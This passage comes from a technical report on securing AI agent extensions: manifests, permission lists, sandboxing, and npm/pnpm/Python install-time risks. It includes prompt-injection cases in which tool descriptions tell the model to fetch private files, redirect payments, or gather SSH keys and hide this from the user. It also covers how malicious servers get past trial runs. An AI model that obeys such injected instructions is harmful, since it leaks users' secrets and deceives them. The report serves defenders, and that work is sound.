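A valid manifest therefore identifies a plugin without describing what it does. The host has to download the package and look through its folders even to learn which components it contains. Sahu proposes letting authors declare those components in the manifest, so that marketplaces and hosts could show them before installation. This would improve the installation screen, but the list would still come from the publisher, and the dishonest invoice-reader would submit the same list as the honest one.

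The study also found that names are a poor way to identify what the user has approved. Of the 31,901 plugins that offered a named component such as a skill or hook, 81% shared at least one name with another plugin. Three hundred repository owners used the name `code-reviewer`. Agent Plugins has no rule for which component the host should use when names clash. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a similar problem, since two servers can offer tools with the same name. Its specification warns hosts not to rely on a server's self-reported name to tell them apart. A host that stores the clerk's permission under the bare name `read_invoice` may apply it to somebody else's tool.

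### Harm in well-formed messages

Malicious code can do damage without breaking any format. In 2025, an npm package called postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service that had no involvement in the package. According to Postmark, an impostor built trust over 15 versions, then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly sent a blind copy of users' emails to an outside party. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reported findings by the security company Koi Security that the package, which had 1,500 downloads a week, copied a legitimate project and added a single line of code.

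A user could have read and approved every email and still had them all copied to the extra recipient, because the server added that address after the host would have passed on a valid request with the right recipient and text. Network permission might not have helped much either, since a blind copy is just another address on the message and the mail service that the extension was supposed to contact could deliver it. Ge's condition could also hold if the declared permission was to send mail through that service, but tool integrity would not. Stopping the theft would have required checking the recipients after the server had prepared the message, for example in a proxy outside the server process. An install permission limited to one version would at least have kept users of the earlier versions from receiving the new code automatically.

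The other kind of harm is aimed at the model. Schema validation checks only that a tool's description is text, so a dishonest publisher can include instructions in it, such as telling the model to fetch a private file before using the tool. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a scenario in which a security team approves a server and an attacker later rewrites the description of its file-reading tool to make the model leak data.

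The model may follow invoice-reader's instructions even if the clerk refuses every call to that tool, because it may carry them out with another tool the clerk has already approved. A safer host would show new descriptions to the user or an administrator first, and withhold them from the model until someone has allowed calls to the tool.

Tools can also carry annotations, which are optional statements about their behavior, such as that a tool only reads data. The Model Context Protocol requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A host that skips the approval prompt for any tool labelled "read-only" lets the publisher decide whether the user gets asked.

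### What validation is good for

Validation is still useful. It catches typing errors and malformed files before they cause confusing failures, and it stops a package from pointing the host at files outside its folder. It also lets the host reject one broken server and keep the rest of the plugin working.

Validation also makes other permissions easier to enforce. A host can apply a rule such as "ask before posting more than €500" only if each call gives the sum as a number in a known field, `amount`. If `post_entry` accepted a free-form sentence instead, the host would need a language model to interpret each request, and Pelov notes that two such systems could reach different decisions about the same call. A strict schema can also reject unexpected fields, so that the clerk sees everything the host is about to send. Schema validation cannot distinguish a correctly written path to an invoice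 from one to a password file, so the host has to check what the arguments refer to separately.

In the invoice-reader example, a valid manifest should let the host show the clerk a set-up screen, and a valid configuration should let it show exactly what it would launch, but neither should cause the host to launch anything.

### Why the standard leaves permissions to each host

The maintainers of Agent Plugins deliberately left out permissions and sandboxing. Kirschner describes version 1.0 as a minimum that compatible hosts can share, with each host responsible for approval prompts, sandboxing and trust decisions. New features are supposed to wait until several hosts need them and are prepared to implement them the same way. The common format omits hooks for a similar reason, since hosts don't yet agree on how hooks should behave or what security hooks need.

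When Google joined the project in August 2026, its engineers Hou, Wang and Blount gave a more specific reason in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (2026). They point out that a code editor, a command-line tool and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users. A company may want an administrator to approve every extension, while a developer working alone may want to decide for themselves, so a single approval process would suit some of these hosts badly.

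This is a good argument against standardizing the prompts or the sandbox, but a weaker one against a common way to list the files and destinations a plugin needs, because each host could still decide what to do with the list. The omission also has a downside for users, who can move a plugin to another host unchanged but can't bring its restrictions along. The same valid copy of invoice-reader might run in a tight sandbox on the clerk's office computer and with full access to the clerk's files at home. Because the package contains no standard list of what it needs, each host has to work out what a tight sandbox should allow.

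## Working out which permissions an extension needs

When a package doesn't list the access it needs, someone has to write the list before the host grants anything. For invoice-reader, that means deciding which folders the server may open, which addresses it may contact and whether it may start other programs. If the list leaves out access the extension needs, the extension breaks in the middle of the clerk's work, and if the list includes more than that, an attacker who takes over the extension can use the extra access.

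The evidence can come from the publisher's description, the code, or a trial run in which the host confines the server and records what it does. A careful reviewer needs all three, because each leaves out things that the others can show.

### The publisher's description

An extension's description is the easiest evidence to check, and it explains what the extension is for, which code often doesn't. But it may not match what the code does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* used a language model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions from 2,214 servers with the code behind them, and found mismatches in 9.93%.

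Most of the mismatches concerned what a tool does, and the most common kind was a description that claimed features the code lacked. If a description promises a search of local and cloud files but the code searches only local ones, a reviewer who trusts the description will grant network access the tool doesn't need. Descriptions can also omit side effects, so a permission list based on them will leave out access the code uses. In the study's example, a weather tool also saves the city the user asked about, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

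According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of published skills, a skill's `allowed-tools` field only lists tools that the agent may use without asking. In at least one major agent, the field removes the prompts for those tools and leaves every other tool available, so a reviewer would be wrong to read it as a limit. Half of the skills in the study showed evidence of running shell commands, and seven in ten had at least one elevated capability. Most of this access was not declared in a form that a user could inspect before installation.

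### What the code uses

Static analysis means examining code without running it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned 2,562 servers for calls to sensitive functions. A similar scan in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that network requests were by far the most common sensitive function, appearing in more than 2,700 servers. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, had language models read the code and documentation of 296 popular servers and list what each one needed.

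| Study | Servers | Use the network | Use files | Run other programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Li and colleagues | 2,562 from one marketplace | 56% | 24% | 48%, counting other system functions too |
| *My Credentials, Please* | 4,806 that started successfully | Not measured | 44% | Not measured |
| Bühler and colleagues | 296 with the most GitHub stars | 83% | 74% read, 49% write | A small minority |

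The figures for file access range from a quarter to three quarters, partly because the studies used different samples and methods. Li, Li and colleagues did not scan third-party libraries, so they could miss a server that opens files only through one. *My Credentials, Please* relied on a language model to interpret each server's tools. It also found 787 servers that could use files although their main function was something else, so a server's category is a poor guide to what it can access.

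Both studies in the table that measured network use found it in more than half of servers. A reviewer therefore learns very little from a list that only records "uses the network", and has to find out which addresses the server contacts.

Code analysis often misses the network addresses a server contacts. One malicious server in the AgentBound tests, a copy of a Google Maps tool, assembled its real destination from number codes while running, so a search of its code for web addresses would have found only Google's. Analysis also misses code that the server downloads later, and a remote server's operator may run something different from the code it publishes.

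A more basic difficulty is that code shows what a program does, which may not be what it should do. If a reviewer derives the dishonest invoice-reader's permission list entirely from its code, the list will include the clerk's home folder because the program reads it, and somebody will still have to ask why an invoice reader needs that access.

### How AgentBound turns a capability into a permission

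AgentBound is the most complete published attempt at such a list for MCP servers. It borrows the idea of an Android manifest. Each server comes with a JSON file containing a short description of its purpose and the capabilities it needs, chosen from a fixed vocabulary of 17. These are the main ones:

| Resource | Capability names |
|---|---|
| Files | `mcp.ac.filesystem.read`, `mcp.ac.filesystem.write` |
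| Network | `mcp.ac.network.client`, `mcp.ac.network.bluetooth` |
| System | `mcp.ac.system.env.read` (environment variables), `mcp.ac.system.exec` (shell commands) |
| Peripherals | `mcp.ac.peripheral.camera`, `mcp.ac.peripheral.microphone`, `mcp.ac.peripheral.speaker`, `mcp.ac.peripheral.screen.capture` |
| Others | `mcp.ac.location`, `mcp.ac.notifications.post`, `mcp.ac.clipboard.read`, `mcp.ac.clipboard.write` |

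A capability in the manifest gives the server no access until the user specifies what it covers, when the agent first runs the server. For `mcp.ac.filesystem.read`, the clerk would choose the invoices folder and make it read-only. For `mcp.ac.network.client`, the clerk would approve the ledger's exact address. A publisher whose server contacts only one service can put that address in the manifest in advance. If a value changes with each run, such as the folder, the user has to consent again every time, which could become tiresome.

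AgentBound then starts the server in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own view of the files and network. The container starts with no privileges, and AgentBound adds only the folders, environment variables and addresses that the user approved.

AgentBound aborts the run if the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, such as an environment variable when the manifest lacks `mcp.ac.system.env.read`. Once the server is running, it can't open folders the user didn't approve, because they don't exist inside the container, and a firewall blocks connections to unapproved addresses. AgentBound enforces these limits without the server's cooperation or changes to its code.

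The prototype can limit access to files, environment variables and network addresses in detail, but can only switch a device such as a camera on or off. It also installs the server's package inside the container before applying the network limits, because the installer has to download files, so a hostile install script could probably read any folder the clerk had approved and send its contents anywhere.

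### How accurate the generated manifests were

Few publishers will write a manifest without help, so Bühler and colleagues built a generator. A small language model examines the server's code five times and drafts a manifest each time, with a reason for every capability. A larger model then compares the drafts with the code and writes the final version. Generating manifests for all 296 servers cost $99.25, which covers one run with AgentBound's vocabulary and another with Android's for comparison.

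The paper reports 80.9% accuracy, but from a small sample. The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% never replied. Of those who did, 17 accepted the manifest, 4 rejected it and 4 were still discussing it. The accuracy figure is 17 out of 21, which excludes the undecided developers. Developers who answer an automated message from a stranger may also not be typical. One developer objected that the server needed only a few named environment variables, not all of them. Another pointed out that the manifest included file access for a server that only called web services.

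Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generator agreed with them on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96.4%. Many of those decisions were easy, such as whether a server needs Bluetooth, which hardly any do. The whole manifest matched exactly for 28 of the 48 servers, which is a stricter test.

Of the 29 errors, 23 were capabilities the generator left out. The developers hadn't reported any omissions, which suggests they checked less closely than the researchers did. Omissions are usually the safer error, because the server stops working and somebody notices. An unnecessary capability causes no visible problem until an attacker uses it.

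Other research also suggests treating a model's list as a draft. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites the AuthBench benchmark, in which coding agents frequently left out necessary permissions and included unnecessary ones. Checking by hand is fairly quick. Each AgentBound researcher took eight hours to write 24 manifests from scratch, about twenty minutes per server.

### What AgentBound blocked

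Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server that tried to steal an SSH key. It succeeded when it ran without restrictions. When they blocked its network access, it read the key but could not send it. When they also restricted its file access, it could not read the key.

They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections and counted nine attacks that AgentBound prevented. It stopped the fake Google Maps server, for example, because the hidden destination was not on the list. It could not stop attacks that stayed within the permissions. One server's tool description contained an instruction to send cryptocurrency transfers to a different address, using a second server that was allowed to make transfers. Another server needed database access to work, and a flaw in it let attackers tamper with its queries.

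The researchers wrote or checked most of the manifests for these tests by hand, and generated the rest from the original, harmless versions of the servers. The results therefore show that AgentBound can enforce a good manifest, but not that the generator would produce one from a malicious package.

The slowdown was small. Operations such as reading a file or fetching a page took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux. Starting a server took roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds longer, not counting the time to download and install it. A user waiting several seconds for a model's reply is unlikely to notice either delay.

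### Recovering tools and paths

AgentBound's manifests cover what the server process can reach. The host also needs a list of the tools the model can call and how risky each one is. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) derives this list by combining code analysis with test runs.

AgenTRIM first searches the code for anything that looks like a tool. For each candidate, a language model writes a request that should cause the agent to use it. AgenTRIM runs the agent on that request in a controlled environment and checks the execution record to see whether the tool ran and what its inputs and outputs were. It then writes a new description of the tool based on what happened, and labels the tool high-risk if it makes lasting changes outside the agent. By that rule, `read_invoice` is low-risk and `post_entry` is high-risk.

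Across 500 test agents, AgenTRIM found 99.7% of the tools and reported none that didn't exist. All 500 agents drew on the same pool of 20 tools, so the test was narrower than the number of agents suggests. Without the check against the execution record, or with a language model judging instead, AgenTRIM missed far more tools and reported some that didn't exist. The record covers only inputs and outputs, so a tool that returned the right invoice details but also copied the file elsewhere could still get a description that doesn't mention the copying.

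The scanner in *My Credentials, Please* works out which file paths a tool may access. A language model first drafts a list of folders from the server's launch settings, such as its working directory, the tool's description, and any arguments that contain paths. The scanner then adds any other paths the code needs and separates folders the tool may change from those it may only read. For a tool that stages files in a Git repository, the result was write access to the project folder and read access to the program's own libraries.

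The scanner then tests the draft list with decoy credentials placed outside the permitted folders. It first runs a malicious request without a sandbox to confirm that the tool can leak the credentials. It then runs an ordinary request and the same malicious request inside the sandbox, where the ordinary one must succeed and the malicious one must fail. The ordinary request would be a useful standard check for hosts, since it shows whether the list grants enough permissions for the job. The researchers did not measure how often their lists were correct.

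They also assumed that the server's code was honest and that only its inputs were hostile. This matters to anyone who borrows the method, because a scanner that adds every path the code uses to the list would give the dishonest invoice-reader the access it was written to get.

### What a trial run can prove

In a trial run, the reviewer starts the server in a sandbox, with sample invoices and decoy passwords, and records every file it opens and every connection it attempts. The recording has to begin before the process starts, because code can run well before the first tool call. A trial catches what code analysis misses, including the behavior of libraries and addresses that a program builds as it runs.

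But a trial can prove only that a server misbehaves, not that it is safe, since the server may behave differently later.

A malicious extension can pass a trial by behaving normally for the first few tool calls. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report for the company Pillar Security, describes a case from August 2026 in which an MCP server called productivity-suite offered two tools that worked normally, one for formatting text and one for summarizing it. After a client had made three tool calls, the server began returning different tool descriptions and prompts, which told the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud passwords and other secrets, and to hide this from the user.

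A reviewer who tried each tool once would have made two calls and seen nothing wrong. The server counted calls separately for each client, so a longer test could also have missed the change if it connected as a new client each time. Fetching the tool descriptions again after three calls in one session would have revealed the change, but the server's author could just as easily have set it to happen after three hundred calls or on a particular date.

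Fogel found the trigger in the server's public source code, so here reading the code worked better than a short trial. The attacker had tried to spread the server by proposing changes to 23 unrelated projects within 74 minutes, but none had merged the change through GitHub when Fogel reviewed them.

Even a perfect permission list for productivity-suite would not have been enough, because the server relied on the agent to open files with other tools instead of opening any itself.

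### The list for invoice-reader

Suppose a reviewer at the clerk's company has read invoice-reader's code and run it in confinement on twenty sample invoices. The reviewer lists a permission only if the code or the trial shows that the extension uses it and the job requires that use. During the trial, the server tried to contact an analytics service at start-up. The reviewer blocked the connection, found that both tools still worked, and left the address off the list.

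| Permission | Limit | Reason | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install | One exact version | The reviewer examined only that version | Whether the publisher's account is secure |
| Build | Compile the PDF library, with no network and no personal files | The server needs the library, which has no ready-made version for this machine | What the compiled library does with unusual PDFs |
| Enable: read files | The invoices folder, the server's own program files and the system libraries it loads | `read_invoice` opens PDFs, and the program has to load its own code | Whether some invoices need fonts stored elsewhere |
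| Enable: write files | A private temporary folder | The PDF library wrote temporary files for scanned pages | Whether it always deletes them |
| Enable: environment | One variable, holding the ledger access token | `post_entry` has to log in | Whether the token permits more than posting entries |
| Enable: other programs | None | Neither tool started one in the trial | Whether a damaged PDF triggers a repair program |
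| Network | `https://ledger.example.com:443` | `post_entry` sends entries there | What else the server might send to the ledger |
| Call: `read_invoice` | Files in the invoices folder, under a standing rule | The clerk wants to process invoices in batches | Whether an invoice contains instructions aimed at the model |
| Call: `post_entry` | Ask every time, showing the account and amount | It changes the company's accounts | Whether the server posts exactly what the clerk approved |

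The host refuses everything else, including the clipboard, the camera and the rest of the home folder. Some of the unknowns will probably cause refusals later, perhaps when a supplier sends an invoice with an unusual font. The host should record the refusal and let the reviewer decide whether to add the font folder. If it added every refused path automatically, a malicious server could get access to any file by trying to open it.

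## Installing an extension without running its code

The install permission on the reviewer's list covers one exact version of invoice-reader and does not let the host run any of it. A host can stay within that limit by following a short procedure:

1. Turn the request into exact version numbers, for the extension and for every library it depends on.
2. Download each package as an archive.
3. Compute a digest of each archive, which is a short fingerprint of its contents, and compare it with the digest on record.
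4. Unpack the archives into a folder set aside for the extension.
5. Read the manifest as data.
6. Stop.

A matching digest proves only that the file is identical to the one whose digest was recorded. If the reviewer recorded the digest of the copy they examined, a match shows that the clerk is getting that copy. If the host takes the digest from the registry (the server that distributes the packages) during the download, a match shows only that the file arrived undamaged. A bad version published by an attacker would also match, because the registry would supply the digest of that version.

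Unpacking an archive can also be dangerous. OSV's security advisory *PYSEC-2026-3721* (2026) describes a flaw in pip, the standard installer for Python packages, that could let a malicious package index place files anywhere on the disk, even if the package contained nothing that runs during installation. A misplaced file can be as dangerous as a running program, for example if it replaces a program the user starts every day. The host should therefore unpack archives in a process that can write only to the extension's folder.

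According to Robert, who compared several package managers after npm changed its rules in July 2026, Composer for PHP never runs install scripts from dependencies, and Go has never run package code during installation. By contrast, npm ran such code by default for sixteen years.

### Lifecycle scripts and implicit builds

An npm package can declare lifecycle scripts, commands that npm runs automatically at set points. Before version 12, npm would have installed invoice-reader by first downloading and unpacking every library the extension needed, directly or indirectly. It would then have checked each package's manifest, `package.json`, for commands named `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall`, and run any it found, in that order, with the clerk's full permissions. Packages fetched from Git repositories could also run a `prepare` script.

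Legitimate packages use these scripts to compile code or download a large program they depend on. npm's *Config* shows that npm runs them in the background by default and doesn't display their output, so the clerk would not have seen what they did.

A package can also run code during installation without declaring a script, so a reviewer can't rule this out by checking the manifest for install scripts. JavaScript libraries that contain C or C++ code usually come with a build file called `binding.gyp`. According to npm's documentation on scripts, if this file is in the package's top-level directory and the manifest has no `install` or `preinstall` script, npm runs `node-gyp rebuild` to compile the code.

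### The Phantom Gyp attack

In June 2026, attackers used implicit builds to spread Miasma, a worm that steals developers' credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of their packages. Likhith (2026), in *Miasma npm Supply Chain Attack*, named the technique "Phantom Gyp" and counted 57 compromised packages and more than 286 malicious versions, all published in under two hours. Most of the packages belonged to one maintainer. The most downloaded was the official library of a voice AI service, with over 408,000 downloads a month.

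The attackers added a build file to each package. The file format allows a command where a file name would normally go, and the build tool runs the command to get the name. The attackers used a command that started their own program. According to Snyk's *Node-gyp Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), the command ran while the build tool was still working out its configuration, before any compiler ran, and the file was set up to compile nothing.

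Snyk also examined the manifests and found only scripts for ordinary development tasks, such as testing and formatting. None were install scripts, so security tools that read only the manifest's script fields had nothing to flag. The manifests were accurate about the scripts they declared, and a stricter schema would not have helped.

Likhith installed one infected package on a monitored build machine. The build tool started about two seconds into the installation, and the attackers' program started about a second and a half later. The upload of stolen credentials began after 13 seconds. Nobody had started the package or called any of its functions. The worm also planted start-up commands for coding agents in repositories it could write to.

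Checking where the packages came from would not have been a reliable defense, because the attackers published through the maintainers' real accounts and the worm could forge provenance attestations, which are signed records of how and where a package was built. A host following the six-step procedure would probably have accepted and stored the infected files, but they would not have run. An ordinary npm installation did not require the build permission.

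### npm 12

npm 12, released on 8 July 2026, changed three defaults, which GitHub, the company that runs npm, lists in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). npm no longer runs dependencies' lifecycle scripts or implicit builds unless the user has approved them. It also no longer fetches dependencies from Git repositories or from arbitrary web addresses unless the user allows it.

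The restriction on Git closes a hole in npm's long-standing `--ignore-scripts` option, which turns off every lifecycle script. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that a Git dependency could include a settings file that sets which program npm uses as Git. npm could then run any program the file specified during installation, even with scripts turned off.

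Approvals apply to one version by default. If the reviewer approves the build of version 2.4.1 of the PDF library and npm later installs 2.4.2, npm skips the build until somebody approves the new version. A denial covers every version, and a bulk approval does not undo it. According to npm's page on approvals, npm can't pin an approval to a version if the project's lockfile, which records the exact packages to install, doesn't give the package's download address. In that case, npm approves the package by name alone and prints a warning. A host that relies on these approvals should check the lockfile for entries without a download address.

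npm stores approvals in the project's `package.json`. Global installations, which make a program available throughout the user's account, have no project, and neither do packages run through `npx`. The approval command fails for a global installation, and the user has to name the trusted packages on the command line or save them in their personal settings. A saved entry then applies to later global and `npx` installations as well, which makes it broader than an approval for a single project.

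If an agent host runs `npm install` inside an extension's own folder, npm treats the extension as the project, which in effect lets the publisher grant the build permission. npm runs the extension's own scripts, which npm 12 does not block, and reads the list of approved dependencies from the publisher's `package.json`. The publisher can also include a settings file that turns Git dependencies back on.

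A host can avoid this by creating its own empty project and adding the extension as a dependency. It should also pass `--ignore-scripts` and `--allow-git=none` on the command line, where they override settings in files.

### pnpm and Python

pnpm, another package manager for JavaScript, turned off dependencies' install scripts eighteen months before npm did.

| Version | Released | Unapproved install script | Newly published versions |
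|---|---|---|---|
| pnpm 10 | January 2025 | Skipped | Available at once, unless the user sets a delay |
| pnpm 11 | April 2026 | Skipped, and the installation fails | Available after one day |
| npm 12 | July 2026 | Skipped with a warning | Available at once, unless the user sets a delay |

pnpm 10 initially left a gap for packages from Git repositories, whose `prepare` scripts could still run. Kochan, pnpm's lead maintainer, announced in *pnpm 10.26* that these would need approval too. Version 11 then made several optional protections the default. As Kochan explains in *pnpm 11.0*, one of them is the one-day wait, which gives other people time to discover a malicious release.

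The wait helps only if somebody discovers the problem and acts on it within the day. Snyk wrote about Phantom Gyp the day after the attack began, when the malicious versions could still be downloaded. A host should therefore check for warnings as well as wait. Robert points out that the wait also delays urgent security fixes.

The current version, pnpm 12, goes a little further towards separate permissions. pnpm's *Build Settings* describes a `permissions` setting with one entry for whether a package may run its build scripts and another for which of its agent skills pnpm may link into the folders where agents look for them. A user can therefore accept a package's skills and refuse its build scripts. But pnpm also runs custom code from a project file, `.pnpmfile.mjs`, even if the user has turned off all scripts, so a host should not run pnpm inside an unreviewed extension's folder either.

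Whether installing a Python package can run its code depends on the package's format. A wheel contains files that are ready to install, so the installer only copies them into place. A source distribution must first be built, and the build can run any code the publisher has included. pip's *Secure installs* recommends combining `--only-binary :all:`, which rules out source distributions, with `--require-hashes`, which checks every file against a recorded digest.

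Source distributions can run code even before installation. In 2022, Checkmarx's *Automatic execution of code upon package download on Python package manager* reported that downloading a package with pip triggered code for about a third of the packages on PyPI, Python's main registry, because pip had to run code to read their metadata. The developers of uv, a newer Python package manager, noted in *Add `--no-build`* that uv builds source distributions while working out which versions to install, which would be step one of the six-step procedure. A host that accepts Python extensions should allow only wheels at this stage and require a build permission for every source distribution.

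### Commands that install and start in one step

Many MCP servers come with a start command such as `npx -y invoice-reader`, which can fetch, install and start the package in one step. The `-y` flag skips the confirmation prompt that `npx` would otherwise show before installing.

Even without the `-y`, the clerk won't be asked to confirm the installation. According to npm's documentation, `npx` assumes "yes" whenever its standard input is not a terminal, and a host uses standard input to send messages to a local server. The command can also start the wrong program. If it doesn't specify a version and the host runs it from a project that already contains a package called `invoice-reader`, `npx` uses the project's copy.

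The new defaults in npm 12 do not help much here. `npx` skips unapproved install scripts but then immediately starts the package's main program, where an attacker could put the same code.

In Python, `uvx` does a similar job. According to Astral's *Using tools*, it installs a package and runs its command in an environment isolated from the user's project. This isolation gives the package its own set of libraries, but the program can still read the clerk's files.

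Commands that appear only to start something can also install dependencies. By default, `pnpm exec` first checks whether a project's libraries are up to date and installs them if they aren't. Some plugins similarly install their dependencies through a session-start hook. In these cases, a host acting under the enable permission is also using the install permission, and possibly the build permission.

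### Fetch first, then start offline

The remedy is to finish the installation before the first start, then prevent the start command from downloading anything.

For invoice-reader, the host first records the exact version and digest of every package in a lockfile. It downloads those packages with scripts turned off and compiles any that need it under a build permission. It then replaces `npx -y invoice-reader` with the path of the installed program, so the server starts without the package manager. The host shows the clerk the new command and uses it from then on.

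Some hosts may have to keep the original command, perhaps because a company's configuration tools depend on it. They can use npm's offline mode, which gives an error if a package is missing from the machine. pnpm can also install from a read-only store that already holds every package. If the extension can't write to that store when it runs, it can't alter the code the host will start next time.

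"Offline" here refers only to downloading code, so invoice-reader could still contact the ledger if the clerk has given it network permission. Dependencies should already be in place when a hook tries to install them. If the hook tries to download anything else, the download should fail and the host should log the attempt.

A lockfile can pin a malicious version. Snyk found that the "latest" label again pointed to a clean release for at least some of the packages in the Phantom Gyp attack, but installing from a lockfile that named an infected version would still fetch that version. The reviewer should therefore create the lockfile from versions they have checked, and the host should look for security warnings about those versions before each installation.

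### Building the PDF library

After an installation with scripts off, npm lists invoice-reader's PDF library as having an unapproved install script, with the command `node-gyp rebuild`.

The reviewer learns very little from that command, because npm would show the same one for a package infected by Phantom Gyp. npm's list gives each script's command but not what the script does, such as whether it uses the network or reads environment variables (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*). The reviewer should open the build file and check whether it runs other commands, but should still assume they may have missed something.

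The host therefore runs the build in a sandbox. The build can read the compiler, the system libraries it needs and the library's source code, and can write only to a working copy of the library's folder. It has an empty home folder and no environment variables that contain passwords or tokens. It can't see other processes, which matters because the Miasma program on Likhith's test machine took secrets from another process's memory.

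The build also has no network access. `node-gyp` normally downloads header files for Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and this was one of the expected connections in Likhith's trace. Just turning off the network will break legitimate builds, so the host should download the headers beforehand, verify them and place them in the sandbox.

npm can build one package separately from the rest. Debian's *npm-rebuild* describes installing everything with scripts ignored and then running `npm rebuild` with a package's name and version, which builds only the matching package. The host should name the PDF library here, because the same command without a name would try to build everything.

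During the build, the host records the commands that run, any attempts to use the network, and the name and digest of every file the build writes. It also has to turn on the scripts' output, since npm hides it by default. Afterwards, the host copies the compiled library into invoice-reader's folder, deletes the working copy and ends the permission.

The Phantom Gyp program would still have started in this sandbox. But it needed to download a separate JavaScript runtime before it could do its main work, and that download would have failed. The program would also have found no credentials in the sandbox and had no way to send any out. The host's record would have shown an unexpected download attempt. It would also have shown no compiled library, because the build file was set up to compile nothing.

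An attacker could have the build produce a working PDF library that also steals files once invoice-reader starts. The sandbox can't prevent this, so the host should treat the compiled file like the rest of the extension's code and confine it when it runs.

A company with many clerks could do the build once and distribute the result. pnpm 12 can do this, though Kochan describes the feature in *pnpm 12.0* as a proof of concept. One machine builds a package and signs the output, and other machines check the signature instead of running the build. pnpm does not accept signing settings from a project's own files, because a newly downloaded repository could otherwise get things signed with the machine's key.

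### What breaks when scripts are blocked

With npm 12, a blocked script doesn't normally stop the installation. npm prints a warning and reports success, and the problem appears later, when the program tries to load a library that was never compiled. Gooding lists several popular packages that need approval, including sharp, which processes images, and better-sqlite3, a database library. Playwright and Puppeteer, which control web browsers, also need approval because they use install scripts to download programs.

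In an agent host, this could confuse the clerk, who sees invoice-reader install successfully and then finds that the server crashes on launch or that `read_invoice` returns an error about a missing file. The warning that explains the failure is in an installation log the clerk has never seen. A host can prevent this by turning on npm's `strict-allow-scripts` setting, which makes an unreviewed script an error during installation, as pnpm 11 does by default. The host can then tell the clerk that the PDF library needs a build and ask whether to allow it.

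Publishers can supply compiled versions of their libraries for each operating system so that users need no build permission. However, a compiled file is much harder to review than source code.

Frequent approval requests could weaken the protection. Checkmarx's *npm v12 Lifecycle Script Limits* warns that developers may get tired of reviewing scripts and approve everything, which npm lets them do with a single command. The sandbox limits the damage from a careless approval. If an administrator lets builds run in the sandbox automatically, the host has to ask a person only about the ones that fail.

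### Code that waits for the start

Blocking install scripts doesn't stop an attacker from putting malicious code in the library itself. Checkmarx points out that when a JavaScript program loads a library, any library code outside a function runs immediately, before the program calls any of the library's functions.

In ordinary software development, blocking a package's code during installation still gives people some time to discover that the package is malicious. A developer may install a package on Monday and not run it until Wednesday, by which time somebody may have reported it. An automated build machine may install some packages and never load them. Users of agent extensions benefit much less, because many hosts start a server within seconds of installing it.

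The malicious version of invoice-reader copies the clerk's documents as soon as it starts, so it needs no install script or build file of its own. The six-step procedure would install it unchanged, with the correct digest, and it would do no harm until the host launched it.

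## Enabling an extension and limiting what starts

When the clerk enables invoice-reader, the host launches the program it installed earlier. Several things then happen before the model can call either tool:

1. The host runs the start command, and the operating system creates a process with the clerk's permissions.
2. The process inherits the host's environment variables and working directory, and possibly some of the host's open files.
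3. The runtime that executes the program, such as Node.js or Python, reads its own settings and start-up files.
4. The program loads its libraries, and some of their code runs as they load.
5. The program's own start-up code runs.
6. The host asks the server for its list of tools.

If the extension is a plugin, the host also registers its hooks, including any that run when a session starts.

A clerk cannot block any of the six steps by refusing tool calls. The malicious version of invoice-reader copies documents in step 5, so the host has to set limits on the process before step 1.

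### Start-up code that is hard to see

A reviewer who reads only the program's main file will miss code that runs in steps 3 and 4. In March 2026, attackers used both steps in two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs use models from many providers.

Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, explains that in litellm 1.82.7 the attackers had put their code in one of the library's ordinary files, so a program had to import the library before the code ran. The code was at module level, which means it ran as soon as a program loaded that file.

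Version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM added a file with the extension `.pth` to the folder where Python keeps its libraries. Python reads these files every time it starts. They mainly list extra folders to search for libraries, but Python also executes any line that begins with "import", as Warsaw (2026) describes in *PEP 829*. Once this version was installed, the attackers' code ran whenever any program started in that Python environment, even one that never imported LiteLLM.

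An agent extension led to the discovery of the attack. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (FutureSearch, 2026) reports that an MCP plugin in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had pulled in LiteLLM through another library. The malicious code started a new Python process, which read the same `.pth` file and started another, until the machine crashed. FutureSearch considers this a bug in the malware, and without it the attack would probably have stayed hidden for longer. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports over 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions, which were available for about two and a half hours.

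An installer can copy a `.pth` file into place without running it, so accepting only wheels doesn't keep the file out. If the host keeps all its Python extensions in one environment, installing a new extension can cause its code to run inside another that the clerk enabled months ago. Each extension therefore needs its own environment, and the host should not start Python there before the clerk enables the extension, even to check a version number.

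Python is changing this mechanism. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?*, the project accepted Warsaw's proposal on 24 April 2026 for Python 3.15. Start-up code moves to separate `.start` files, where reviewers can find it more easily, but it still runs automatically. Python's Steering Council approved a three-year phase-out of the old method when it accepted *PEP 829*, and noted that the change closes one route but does not materially change the broader threat.

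Environment variables can also change what a familiar command does, so a reviewer who approves only the command has not approved those changes. Many runtimes read settings from these variables before running the program's code, often for debugging or performance tuning. Some settings make the runtime load an extra file first. Others change where the system looks for programs, so a bare name like `npx` could start a different program.

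### What a user can learn from a consent dialog

The Model Context Protocol has a rule about start commands, SEP-1024, which Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, sets out. It applies to hosts that offer one-click setup of local servers, where a link on a web page supplies the configuration. Before running any command to install or configure the server, the host must:

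- show the exact command, without shortening it, and all its arguments;
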